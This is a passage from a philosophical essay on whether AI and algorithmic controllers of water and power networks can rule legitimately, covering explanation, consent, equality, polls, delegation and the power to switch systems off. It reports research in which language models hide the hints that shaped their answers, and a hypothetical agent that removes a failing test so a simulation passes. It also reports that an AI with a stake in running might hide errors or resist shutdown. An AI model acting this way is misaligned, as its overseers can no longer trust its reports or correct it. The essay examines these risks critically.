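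Danaher's objection to human review is less convincing. He says relying on specialists would replace algocracy with epistocracy. But an engineer who explains a controller to a court isn't ruling anyone. The residents can bring another engineer to contradict her, and the judge decides. Danaher thinks judges and citizens would rarely have the confidence to challenge such experts. That is a real danger, especially if everyone who understands the controller works for the company that sells it. A city could reduce this danger by paying for independent experts.

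### Who is owed an explanation?

Danaher asks what citizens must be able to understand. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, also asks who owes them an explanation and why. His argument has three main steps:

1. Using power for good ends isn't enough. The right people must use it, and in the right way.
2. Members of the political community must be able to tell whether this is happening.
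3. They can tell only if the powerful can explain their decisions, including the part that computers played.

To show why the second step matters, Lazar imagines a town that chooses 1,000 litter constables at random, tells only the people chosen and keeps no record. The next day, a constable orders a man to pick up litter. She can't prove that the town appointed her, and he has no way to find out. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give her authority but failed, because authority depends partly on people being able to know about it.

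Lazar also compares a society that relies on opaque models to a person who bases every decision on a horoscope. He thinks that even if things happen to go well, this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The comparison doesn't quite fit a controller with a proven record, since its success isn't due to chance. But a town that follows the controller without knowing the reasons for its decisions has still given up some self-determination.

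Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations primarily to the whole community, and not only to the person who lost out. A wrongly denied benefit harms one family directly, but everyone has a stake in how officials use the power that citizens have authorised. This has several practical consequences:

- The utility doesn't have to explain every closed valve, but it must be able to explain any of them if asked.
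- It can often explain the system as a whole instead of each decision.
- A reasonably competent citizen should be able to understand the explanation, even if some people don't.
- If full publication would help people cheat or attack the system, the utility can explain it to the public's representatives in private.

The Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme used an automated system to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The system estimated their income by averaging. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging spreads her pay over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in each, even when she had no work. The system would then demand money from her that she didn't owe. Although the arithmetic was simple, only an explanation could show that the government was using a rule it had no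 right to use.

Some people think accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose an effective treatment that doctors don't understand over a less effective one that they do. Lazar replies that medicine has safeguards that public power often lacks. Trials can show whether a treatment works, and patients usually have good reason to trust that their doctors want them to get better. There is no such trial to show whether gardeners should lose more water than households, and a utility's interests may conflict with its customers'.

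The content of the explanation matters too. A popular type, the counterfactual, tells people what would have changed the result. For example, the utility might tell a family that they would have kept their water if they had used 40 litres less a day. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, accepts that such explanations help people get what they want, but argues that they also give the state more power over people. Pamuk imagines a child protection program telling parents to move house or seek mental health treatment if they want to keep their child. The parents would have little choice but to obey, even if they couldn't see why these steps mattered.

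Pamuk argues that publishing technical details mainly empowers AI experts from private companies, because most citizens and officials can't interpret them. Pamuk would instead have governments justify the whole system in terms the public can follow, and say who is responsible for how it distributes benefits and burdens. For the family that lost its water, this would mean explaining why the limit exists, who set it and why it doesn't vary with household size. The family could then campaign to change the rule instead of only learning how to comply with it.

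*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) makes similar suggestions for cases where nobody can explain each decision. An authority could publish stable principles for what its system will and won't do, send short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and let people ask for an impartial review. Abiri is concerned with perceived legitimacy, but these measures could also satisfy Lazar. Danaher would probably want more than a statement of principles, because "we protect vulnerable households" gives only the general aim. A list of who counts as vulnerable, and how much each factor matters, would come closer to what he requires.

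### Do a machine's stated reasons match its decisions?

A language model can write such a letter in seconds, but the letter may not describe what the system did. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how a model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's faults, such as reliance on a misleading correlation.

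*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced the internal steps by which one of Anthropic's models added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible, but it didn't match the method the model had used.

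For harder questions, researchers often test faithfulness with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours another option, such as a remark that a professor prefers C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its explanation mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

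Newer tests compare the notes that a reasoning model writes while working on a problem with the answer it then gives the user. *Lie to Me* (2026) found three models with especially large gaps:

| Model | Working notes that mention the hint | Answers that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These were extreme cases, but the overall pattern was similar. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download, reports a keyword analysis in which 87.5% of working notes acknowledged hints but only 28.6% of answers did. If a utility used such a model, an inspector who could read the model's notes might learn much more than a resident who received only a letter. The notes aren't a perfect record either. The same paper cites research on "Reasoning Theater", in which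 models settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that doesn't affect it.

The exact percentages are uncertain. *Lie to Me* used simple keyword matching for the comparison in the table, and two automatic methods of measuring overall faithfulness gave 69.7% and 82.6%. The methods disagreed most about hints that appealed to the model's tendency to please people. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit the explanations that language models give of themselves. The same model can give different answers and explanations to the same question, and even removing a comma can change the result. A resident who appealed might therefore receive a new decision with a new reason, though nothing about her case had changed.

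These findings don't apply to most of the software that now runs infrastructure. A dispatch program cuts area C because C has the lowest outage cost, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the formula. The problem arises if a utility uses a language model to make decisions, or to explain the decisions of another system that the model can't observe directly.

The utility could also test a stated reason. Suppose the controller's stated reason for cutting off the eastern suburbs is that they had the lowest water pressure. Engineers can take 100 past cases with that stated reason, raise the recorded pressure in the suburbs and leave everything else the same. If the controller still cuts them off in 96 cases, low pressure didn't determine those decisions. The utility then shouldn't give that reason in its letters, though the test wouldn't reveal the real one.

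### Experts are hard to follow too

People also give reasons for their choices that don't match the actual causes. In an experiment reported in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson et al., 2005), participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers then asked them to explain their choice, sometimes after secretly switching the photographs. Most participants didn't notice the switch and readily explained why they had picked a face they had rejected.

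Lazar asks for explanations that people can check without knowing a ruler's motives. If legitimacy required perfect knowledge of those motives, no human government would be legitimate. But an official can show what procedure she followed, what evidence she used, what rationale she presented, whether she treated similar cases alike and who gave her the power to decide. Lazar thinks institutions could meet the same demands when they use algorithms.

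Written reasons can also constrain later decisions. If a judge writes that a tenant won because the landlord gave too little notice, the next tenant in the same position can cite that judgment, whatever the judge's private views. A controller's reasons could work the same way if somebody made it keep to them. If its stated reason for keeping a street's water on is that a resident needs dialysis, dialysis patients on other streets should be able to demand the same treatment. They could not rely on that reason if the controller produced a new explanation each time.

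Citizens already live under decisions whose technical basis they can't follow. The US Federal Reserve publishes its main model of the American economy, but it has several hundred equations, and very few borrowers could use it to work out why their mortgage payments rose. Danaher accepts that people often depend on experts to translate difficult ideas, but he regards this dependence as a compromise and thinks they should overcome it if they can.

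That compromise is tolerable partly because other people can check the experts. Rost points out that legislators, with help from staff economists, can question central bankers and see whether inflation is on target. Likewise, few people would read a judge's 200-page opinion, but a diligent reader could follow it. If no human could follow a machine's reasoning, people couldn't check it this way. Other machines might check it instead, but citizens would then need a reason to trust those machines, and an explanation that only another machine could understand would leave them with the same problem.

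The test is therefore whether independent people can check the system. A central bank can pass even if ordinary citizens find it hard to understand. A simple program that a company keeps secret fails until a court or regulator makes the company disclose it.

### Can a machine violate a duty to explain?

Volkov (2025) gives a more fundamental reply to Danaher in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*. Volkov accepts that opacity can make rule illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of obligations towards the public and of the public's rights. Volkov argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these constraints in the relevant sense. If so, opacity wouldn't count against them as it does against human rulers.

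The part about later violations is plausible. If a water manager keeps her criteria secret, she can spare her cousin's street and nobody can hold her to her duty to treat residents equally. A Dutch case fits this pattern too, because the opacity there violated a right that people held against the state. *The contractual vacuum* recounts that a court in The Hague found that a system for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life because its interference with that right wasn't transparent or foreseeable enough.

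But the Dutch case also shows why the reply doesn't work for most machines. The duty belonged to the government, which couldn't avoid it by using software. A council that installs a water controller still owes residents an explanation, just as a restaurant owner who buys a cooking machine is still responsible for food safety. As long as people are in charge, opacity can make their use of a machine illegitimate even if the machine has no duties.

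Volkov's reply matters more for a controller that people can no longer direct or switch off. Such a controller might violate no duty to explain when it cut off a street, just as a storm that broke the pipes would violate none. But a storm has no right to rule, and the controller's lack of duties would protect it from blame without giving anyone a reason to obey it. That lack might even count against its authority. Rost describes the legal scholar Evan Fox-Decent's theory that a state's authority comes from its obligations to its people, much as a trustee's powers come with a duty to act for someone else. A machine that could owe people nothing couldn't have this kind of authority.

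The reply therefore doesn't show that machine rule is legitimate, and Volkov doesn't claim that it does. Volkov concludes that standards developed for human government apply less strongly to algorithms, and that critics must find new grounds for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate. That seems right for a fully independent machine. Its subjects might object that nobody is left who owes them anything, rather than making the usual complaint that a ruler has failed to do what it owes them.

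Lazar and Volkov still disagree about whether opacity is bad in itself. Suppose two towns have controllers that make exactly the same decisions and never violate anyone's rights, but only one town's residents can check how theirs works. On Volkov's account, opacity alone doesn't make the opaque controller illegitimate. Lazar thinks people who can't tell whether their rulers treat them as equals don't have an equal relationship with those rulers, even if every decision is fair.

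Residents don't know whether the second controller is faultless, and they might not find out if it began to favour one district next year. This weakens the possible objection that Lazar's view is too strict for a faultless controller. Both accounts give the town a reason to have independent people check any controller that could go wrong.

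## Consent, equality and what the public accepts

Even if independent engineers checked the town's water controller and found nothing wrong, a resident could still object that nobody had asked for her consent. Consent theorists consider this objection decisive. They hold that people are naturally free, so only their own agreement can place them under someone else's political authority.

### Consent when nobody can leave

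John Locke gave the classic version of this view in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He distinguished express consent, which people give in words, from tacit consent, which they give by their actions. Few people have ever expressly agreed to their government, so Locke needed tacit consent to cover almost everyone else. He thought people gave it by owning land in a country, lodging there for a week or merely "travelling freely on the highway", so his argument for political obligation rests partly on the use of infrastructure.

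Utilities come closer than governments to having express consent, because new customers usually accept written terms, which might allow an automatic system to ration the supply. A customer's agreement can be valid even though she can't live without electricity, just as a patient who will die without an operation can still validly consent to it. But the surgeon can't make the operation conditional on the patient obeying him in everything else. Similarly, a customer's signature can authorise a utility to connect her home and send her bills, but it is poor evidence that she accepts the weight the utility gives her district when rationing, because she couldn't have had electricity without signing.

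Tacit consent has a similar problem. Locke thought people who had consented only tacitly could leave and join another society, but moving house usually means exchanging one grid for another. A worker whose employer pays only into bank accounts, and whose landlord accepts only transfers, can't easily leave the payment network either. David Hume mocked the argument from tacit consent in 1748, saying we might as well claim that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule because he doesn't jump into the sea.

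Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), accepted that silence can be consent. If the chairman of a board proposes moving a meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections, members who say nothing have agreed. Their silence counts because they know he is asking for their consent, they have time and an easy way to object, and objecting won't do them much harm. People who drive on a highway or turn on a tap are usually not in that position.

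A utility could try to meet these conditions by writing to all 10,000 households in the town, explaining how the controller would ration water, and giving them six weeks to return a card if they objected. If 400 households objected, the controller might have authority over the other 9,600 but not over those 400. But all the households draw on the same reservoir, so the utility would still have to limit how much water the 400 took, even though they had objected.

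Simmons concluded that most people have no general duty to obey their governments, although they often have other good reasons to do what the law requires. By this standard, a machine that rations water without consent has no less right to be obeyed than most parliaments. Some philosophers think this shows that consent theory is too demanding. If they are right, critics of machine rule need an argument that doesn't also apply to almost every democracy.

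### What people would have agreed to

Another option is hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if they were reasonable and well informed. Its advantage is that nobody has to sign anything, or leave the country to refuse. It seems to work when a doctor treats an unconscious patient, and perhaps for the controller on the night of the burst pipe.

But the residents are awake the following week, and the utility can ask them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all. If a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned its value, a court can't force him to sell it at that price on Wednesday. At most, hypothetical agreement is a sign that an arrangement is fair, and then the arrangement is justified by its fairness rather than by consent.

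Reasonable people might also agree to different things. In the earlier electricity shortage, the cheapest plan took a third of C's power, while another cut everyone's by a tenth. If residents had to choose between these plans without knowing where they lived, and the population were spread in proportion to demand, each would have a 30% chance of living in C. They would be choosing between a sure loss of 10% and a 30% chance of losing a third, which is the same loss on average.

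The economist John Harsanyi thought people choosing this way would want the highest average welfare, which could favour the cheaper plan. Rawls thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off, though he was writing about a society's basic institutions, not decisions about power cuts. Somebody must decide how much risk the imaginary residents should accept before hypothetical consent can determine the weights.

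### Christiano and public equality

The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases authority on equality instead. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that a just society must treat its members as equals in a way they can see for themselves. This is difficult because people disagree about what justice requires and tend to judge from their own position. Gardeners and households, for example, may sincerely disagree about whether gardens or baths matter more. If a few people settled these disputes for everyone, the rest would have good reason to suspect that their interests counted for less.

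Giving everyone an equal say treats them as equals in a way that even those who lose the vote can recognise. Someone who ignores the result puts her own judgement above her neighbours'. On Christiano's view, she wrongs them by treating them as inferiors, so citizens owe the duty to obey mainly to each other. This could explain what Rondel thought was missing from theories based only on results. A 300-litre limit expresses the residents' equality if the council voted for it, but not if a controller set it.

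Christiano's account applies to people who never consented, which is its main advantage over Locke's. On his account, a democratic assembly loses its authority if it takes away some citizens' votes or basic liberties, because it then publicly treats them as less than equal. Christiano also worries about groups that lose every vote. If A and B always vote together to cut C first, C's residents have very little reason to believe that their votes count.

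### Could a town vote for a machine ruler?

Christiano does not object to experts working out how to achieve aims that citizens have chosen, and a machine could do the same job. The harder case is a vote to give the controller permanent rule over everything to do with the town's water, including how to weigh competing aims. If the vote is 7,000 to 3,000, everyone has had an equal say in the choice.

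A supporter could add that people would still be equal under the controller, because none of them would have any say. Human government always gives some people more power than others, while the controller would leave the mayor and her cleaner equally powerless. This argument would be hard to answer if equality were all that mattered.

But the residents would still disagree about water after the vote, and would still need a way to correct each other's bias. If the controller weights a household's losses four times as heavily as a gardener's, whoever chose that weight keeps their influence indefinitely, and a gardener who thinks the weight should be two can't change it. Residents would also find the equality hard to see if, as the previous section discussed, nobody could understand how the controller made its decisions.

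People who come of age later have an even stronger complaint. If 1.5% of the town's adults die each year and the same number of young people reach voting age, then after 33 years about half of the adults will have had no vote on the controller. Locke said that a father's agreements can't bind his children. Thomas Jefferson went further in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He used mortality tables to estimate that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every law should expire after that time.

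Madison replied that later generations also inherit benefits, such as improvements their parents borrowed to pay for, and that constantly expiring laws would cause chaos. Most democracies have followed Madison, and people live under constitutions written long before they were born, though they can usually amend them. Germany's constitution forbids some amendments, including any that would abolish democracy, but that rule protects later citizens' say in how they are governed, which a permanent machine ruler would end.

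The town could avoid much of this problem by voting again every few years. Each new generation would then have an equal say, as long as the town could still run its pumps if it voted to remove the controller.

### Experiments on who should decide

Researchers have also tested whether people see decisions made by AI as legitimate. In an early experiment in April 2019, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich gave 572 members of a German volunteer panel a description of how the European Union sets its annual budget. One group read that politicians decided alone, another that an AI did, and a third that politicians passed suggestions made by an AI. All three groups saw the same pie chart of how the money was divided.

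The table shows how ratings on a five-point scale differed from those for politicians alone.

| What people rated | AI suggests, politicians decide | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' say in the process | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Fairness of the process | No clear difference | −0.35 |
| Likelihood of achieving the EU's goals | No clear difference | −0.22 |
| Agreement with the decision | No clear difference | −0.35 |

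People agreed less with the same budget when they believed a machine had set it, so they weren't judging only the result. However, even the politicians scored only 1.9 out of 5 for how much say they gave citizens. The volunteers were unusually well educated, and they were promised "optimal results" without being told what the AI would optimise. The experiment therefore can't show how people would react if an elected parliament had publicly chosen the AI's aims.

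*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) reports a later experiment, from the summer of 2022, in which 1,205 people in Germany read about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version a citizens' council selected possible areas, and in the other an AI did so using data that included local acceptance. A public authority made the final decision in both. Participants rated citizens' say in the decision 0.23 points lower when the AI selected the areas, but there was no detectable difference in how fair they found the process, what results they expected or whether they accepted the decision.

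That gap is small, given that only one version had a citizens' council. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge that the council may explain the gap better than the AI does. Half the participants also read a minister's warning that energy had become a weapon, but this had no detectable effect on how legitimate they found either arrangement. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that an emergency would make people welcome AI. The experiment did not test an AI that decided alone.

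British participants reacted much more strongly when they read that AI might be hard to remove. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 people descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some read about officials doing the work, some about AI and its benefits, and others about the same benefits and a risk. The risk was that the government would come to depend on the AI, that nobody could effectively challenge it, or that nobody could understand it.

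| What people read | Feeling of lost control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI helps, with benefits | About 4.5 |
| The same, but people can't effectively challenge it | 5.36 |
| The same, but government depends on it | 5.43 |
| The same, but nobody can understand it | 5.43 |

The benefits alone raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, even though people felt they had less control over it. Adding any of the three risks brought trust below its level with human officials. The share of people who felt a loss of control was 45.4% with officials and 81.6% with a dependent government. Wuttke and colleagues use "failure by success" to describe the possibility that a system spreads because it works well, until people notice what they have given up. Their comparison is somewhat lopsided because no version warned people about the faults of human officials.

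Support for giving a decision to an AI can depend on how people see the human who would otherwise make it. In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) asked about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024 whether an AI should set the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Donald Trump had first appointed Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, and Joe Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully link Powell to either party. Support for the AI rose when people learned that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. A conference paper on the experiment by DiGiuseppe, Rommel and Kern puts the difference at 35% of a standard deviation. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person told this was more favourable to the AI than about 64% of the comparison group.

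These respondents may have wanted to take control of interest rates away from their opponents more than they wanted to give it to a machine. Such support could disappear after the next appointment. It also depends on seeing the AI as neutral, but weighing inflation against jobs, as the Taylor rule does, isn't neutral.

Most people seem to want AI to have a limited role. *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) found that strong majorities in six countries preferred human decision-makers across ten scenarios, most of them involving serious risks. A small 2023 study of energy allocation, *What factors influence individuals' perception of trust in AI decision-making*, also found a preference for human decision-makers among 169 people who considered a panel of experts, a European public AI and an American private one. British participants in *How do citizens perceive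 the use of Artificial Intelligence* wanted AI to advise, but with much less weight than politicians, citizens or experts.

An AI with a minority of the weight in political decisions can still have a lot of power. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of people would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. If weight worked like votes, the politicians would have 75 votes and the AI 25. If the politicians split 45 to 30, the AI could join the smaller side and win by 55 to 45. It would decide every issue on which fewer than two-thirds of the politicians agreed. People who approve of the 25% weight may not realise that it would give the AI this much power.

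### What the polls asked

American polls published in 2026 show concern about AI more clearly than they show who people think should govern. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it had done too much. Annenberg also reported that 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found mixed views about AI's risks and benefits among 2,519 adults surveyed in October 2025.

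Annenberg's question about regulation doesn't measure whether people would accept machine rule, because someone who wants stricter rules for AI companies might still let an AI manage a reservoir, while someone who likes chatbots might not. A December 2025 poll by Rasmussen and the free-market Heartland Institute came closer to measuring this. The Washington Times (2025) reports that 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 39 would support taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control most policy decisions. According to The Christian Post's *Survey*, the poll had 1,496 respondents and a margin of error of three points.

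The question began "If AI continues to improve", but it left out who would choose the AI's aims and whether voters could later take the power back. The British experiment suggests that mentioning the second point could change many answers. Respondents also didn't have to imagine losing something because of the AI's decision. According to research that Lünich and colleagues cite, about half of Germans generally accept onshore wind farms, but only 35% do if one is within 500 metres of their home. Support for a machine that rations water could fall in the same way on the streets it cuts off.

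Opinions also change. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two waves of a survey about decisions such as loans, hiring and prisoner release, and found that people had become less willing to accept AI. Starke and Lünich's results from 2019 may therefore be a poor guide to what Germans think in 2026.

### What acceptance can and can't do

Public acceptance is an attitude and doesn't amount to consent, which is an act that changes what other people may do. A resident who rates the controller four out of five in a survey hasn't given anyone permission to ration her water. One person's approval can't stand in for another's consent either. A majority vote can bind those who lose it, but on Christiano's view this is because they had an equal say, not because most people liked the outcome.

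Even real consent may not be enough. Locke thought nobody could hand over more power than they had, and that nobody had absolute, arbitrary power even over their own life. If he was right, a town couldn't give a machine unlimited power over its residents, even by a unanimous vote. People can also agree because they don't know something important. The residents' calm acceptance didn't justify the rota that spared the favoured streets, and their signatures wouldn't justify a secret exemption either.

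Acceptance matters because infrastructure often depends on people cooperating. On the evening of 6 September 2022, during a heatwave, California sent a text alert asking people to save electricity. Demand fell by more than 1,000 MW within minutes, and the grid operator avoided rolling blackouts. In the invented shortage, a voluntary saving of 10% would remove the need to choose between A, B and C. People who distrust whoever is asking may leave the air conditioning on, and the operator then has to cut them off.

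Acceptance also helps arrangements last, as Weber argued, but this can be as true of unfair arrangements as of fair ones. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an experiment with 181 people that tested an AI system that interviews people about their experiences of an issue and displays these alongside predicted support for a policy. Every participant saw decisions that went against their preferences, but those who explored the display found the decisions more legitimate and reported more trust and a better understanding of other people's views.

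Political scientists call this willingness to accept defeat "losers' consent", though in the terms used here it is acceptance. After the burst pipe, a similar display could help people in the eastern suburbs understand what the water meant to hospital patients. If its stories were moving enough, it could also make them more willing to accept a plan that spared the well connected.

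## Delegation and the power to take control back

Making a decision easier to accept doesn't give people any power to change it. Councils normally keep that power over their staff through delegation, in which a principal gives an agent a limited task and can monitor, correct, dismiss and replace it. If a town can treat its water controller the same way, the controller needs no authority of its own, because it only uses the town's. Residents don't each have to consent, and nobody has to claim that the controller should rule because it performs well. But the arrangement works only if the town can dismiss the controller in practice.

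### From voters to a machine

Voters elect a legislature, the legislature sets up an agency, and the agency uses a system, often bought from a company. Complaints about the system have to go back up the same chain. Suppose a parliament decides that homes with life-supporting equipment must keep their power in a shortage. The energy agency keeps a register of these homes, and its supplier programs the controller to read the register every January. A man who comes home from hospital with a ventilator in March then loses his power in a shortage, even though nobody disobeyed an instruction. The chain can still be legitimate if his complaint reaches someone who can work out what happened and have the software changed.

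*Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies four old problems from the law of agency to AI. Agents know things their principals don't, they may exceed their authority or serve someone else's interests, and they may pass work on to agents of their own. The paper quotes an American summary of the law, which says a principal's control is always incomplete because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". These problems hardly arise with a protective relay, which is close to being such an automaton, but they do arise with a controller that learns, or one that gets its forecasts from another company's AI without the agency knowing.

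Delegation also assumes that the principal can set the terms. Wuttke and colleagues point out that governments formally define what an AI system may do, but that vendors, standardised products and dependence on existing infrastructure often reduce governments' control in practice. A small water utility that buys the same controller as 200 others will probably have to accept most of its settings.

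### Central banks and Tucker's conditions

Central banks show that a democracy can keep some control over an institution whose work few voters understand. The law gives the bank a limited mandate, such as keeping inflation near 2%, which makes its results easy to monitor. The governor must answer to legislators, politicians can decline to reappoint her, and the legislature can change the mandate or take the power back. Rost notes that these checks work partly because they are separate. If a bank explains itself badly, a committee may still question its leaders, and they may still lose their jobs.

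In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, works out when such arrangements are legitimate. He starts from the fact that voters can remove a government but not the unelected officials who hold much of its power. Expertise alone doesn't justify protecting officials from voters because, as Tucker explains in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, experts could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians.

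A machine that knows best can advise people instead of governing them. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants it to govern because of its knowledge, and it fails only where there is no time to take advice. Central banks have that time, but the operators of a power grid that needs correcting within milliseconds do not.

Tucker thinks the best reason to delegate is that politicians can't always make believable promises. A government that has promised low inflation may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. If firms expect this, they raise their prices early. Officials who don't need votes, and whose reputations depend on hitting the target, find the promise easier to keep. But governments have trouble keeping promises in almost every field, so this reason alone could justify delegating nearly everything. Tucker therefore adds conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected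 Power Legitimate* reprints from his book. The table applies them to an AI that runs a power grid.

| Tucker's condition for delegating | Could the AI's role meet it? |
|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Yes for a steady frequency, but not for "fair" power cuts until someone defines fairness |
| Public preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Yes for preventing blackouts |
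| Politicians can't credibly commit to the policy themselves | Sometimes, for example if ministers might spare districts whose votes they need |
| The tools should work, and outside experts exist | Yes for older programs, but for learned models only if outsiders can test them |
| The agency makes no big choices about distribution or values | Only if legislators decide how to share losses |
| The legislature can oversee the agency and the policy | Only with good records and independent technical staff |
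| Public esteem can bind the decision-makers to the goal | No, though it can bind the people in charge of the AI |

The condition about distribution is the most restrictive. It would let a machine balance the grid but not choose the outage costs that determine whose power it cuts. Human agencies often fail Tucker's conditions too. He complains that US law requires the federal energy regulator to make sure charges are "just and reasonable", which leaves officials to decide what the policy is.

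If an agency has several goals, Tucker wants the legislature to rank them, so that a lower goal counts only once the agency has met the higher ones. Software can follow such a ranking exactly. In the hypothetical shortage, a parliament could rank the 15% limit on any area's losses above minimising cost, though someone would still have to set the outage costs.

A machine is less suited to Tucker's rule that a committee should make decisions, with one vote for each member. Committees spread power, and the public can learn from their published disagreements which questions are difficult. Five copies of the same model would probably all vote the same way, so their votes would add nothing to one copy's answer. Different models might disagree more usefully, but only if they didn't share training data and mistakes.

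Tucker also wants the law to set out in advance what happens when an agency reaches the limits of its powers in a disaster. Elected politicians may extend those powers, but the agency may not. A grid controller would need a simple fallback plan, such as cutting every area's power by the same percentage, for the minutes before anyone could reach a minister.

### Nobody to punish

An operator who carelessly cuts off a hospital may lose her job, and knowing this makes her more careful, but an AI controller has no job to lose. DeBardeleben (2026) calls this difference "accountability asymmetry" in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. When an AI does harm, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it, not on the system that chose the action.

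DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, imagines an AI agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the program to finish by loosening the error tolerance or removing the test that revealed the problem. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk her career. The agent might make the change even if it foresees that this will hide an error, because it can predict the consequences without suffering them. Engineers can retrain the agent afterwards, but DeBardeleben counts this as repair rather than punishment.

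One could reply that nobody punishes an autopilot either. The law holds manufacturers and airlines responsible, and they have good reasons to make autopilots safe. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but thinks liability has to lead to precautions before the machine acts, because otherwise it matters mainly after the damage is done. The wrong people can also end up paying a fine. If a publicly owned utility is fined $10 million for wrongly cutting off power to a suburb and recovers the money through its charges, the suburb's residents help pay the fine.

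Dismissing a machine also differs from dismissing an official. A new central bank governor brings different judgement to the job, while a utility that removes a faulty controller may replace it with another copy of the same model. Even if the utility finds a better one that prevents further harm, the customers who lost electricity can't hear the old one admit a mistake or see it lose anything, which people also want from a sanction.

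Developers might try to give an AI something to lose, such as its continued operation. DeBardeleben warns that this could backfire, because a system with a stake in staying on might hide its mistakes or resist shutdown. It would be safer to limit what the machine can do and make its actions easy to review and reverse. The process that proposes an action shouldn't also be the only one that approves and audits it. AI agents sometimes worked around restrictions in 2026, so these controls need to be outside the system they limit.

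### A switch that covers a quarter of the network

If nobody can punish a machine, the power to remove it matters more. Suppose a utility needs 120 trained dispatchers to run its network by hand. They staff 24 desks day and night, with five people per desk, and each desk runs an equal share of the network. The utility installs an AI controller and lays off 90 of the dispatchers. Its contract still gives it the right to switch off the controller everywhere, at any time. But the remaining 30 dispatchers can staff only six desks, so the utility can run only a quarter of the network without the machine. Double shifts might raise this to half for a few days.

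Rebuilding the workforce would take years. If the utility trains 30 people a year and 10% of its existing dispatchers leave each year, it will have about 57 dispatchers after one year and 123 after four. A party elected on a promise to remove the controller might face another election before it could do so.

The shortage of dispatchers also reduces the pressure on the utility to treat its customers fairly. Suppose the controller's settings unfairly cost some districts $20 million a year. With 120 dispatchers, running the network by hand would cost an extra $5 million a year, so the council that owns the utility could sensibly switch the controller off. With only 30, switching it off would leave three-quarters of the network without an operator and cause losses of $400 million, so the council would probably put up with the unfair settings. Knowing this, the supplier could charge more to change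 them.

Keeping the other 90 dispatchers would be expensive but perhaps affordable. At $150,000 each, they would cost $13.5 million a year, or $13.50 for each of a million customers. The utility could instead keep a second controller from another company. It could then dismiss either supplier, but it still couldn't manage without automation. If both controllers had the same fault, the utility might have nothing safe to switch to.

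Some networks could never go back to manual control, because parts of the work are too fast for people. For those parts, the power to take control back has to mean the power to change the settings or install a simpler automatic system. For example, a utility can change a relay's settings without training anyone to do the relay's job.

### Why a kind ruler can still be a master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that freedom requires non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's uncontrolled power to interfere, even if that power is never used. On this view, the controller's power over customers matters even if it treats them all well. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this idea to AI, quotes Pettit's 1996 definition, under which one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices the other could make. Pettit calls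 the remedy "antipower", the power that people have over those who govern them. The 90 dispatchers who left the utility were part of its customers' antipower.

The usual example is a slave whose master is kind. The master may leave him alone for years, but could start whipping him tomorrow. A slave who learns to please his master may suffer less interference, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that it would be odd to call him freer as a result. He becomes freer when the law restricts what the master may do to him. Similarly, making a controller better behaved may improve its customers' lives without giving them any more control over it.

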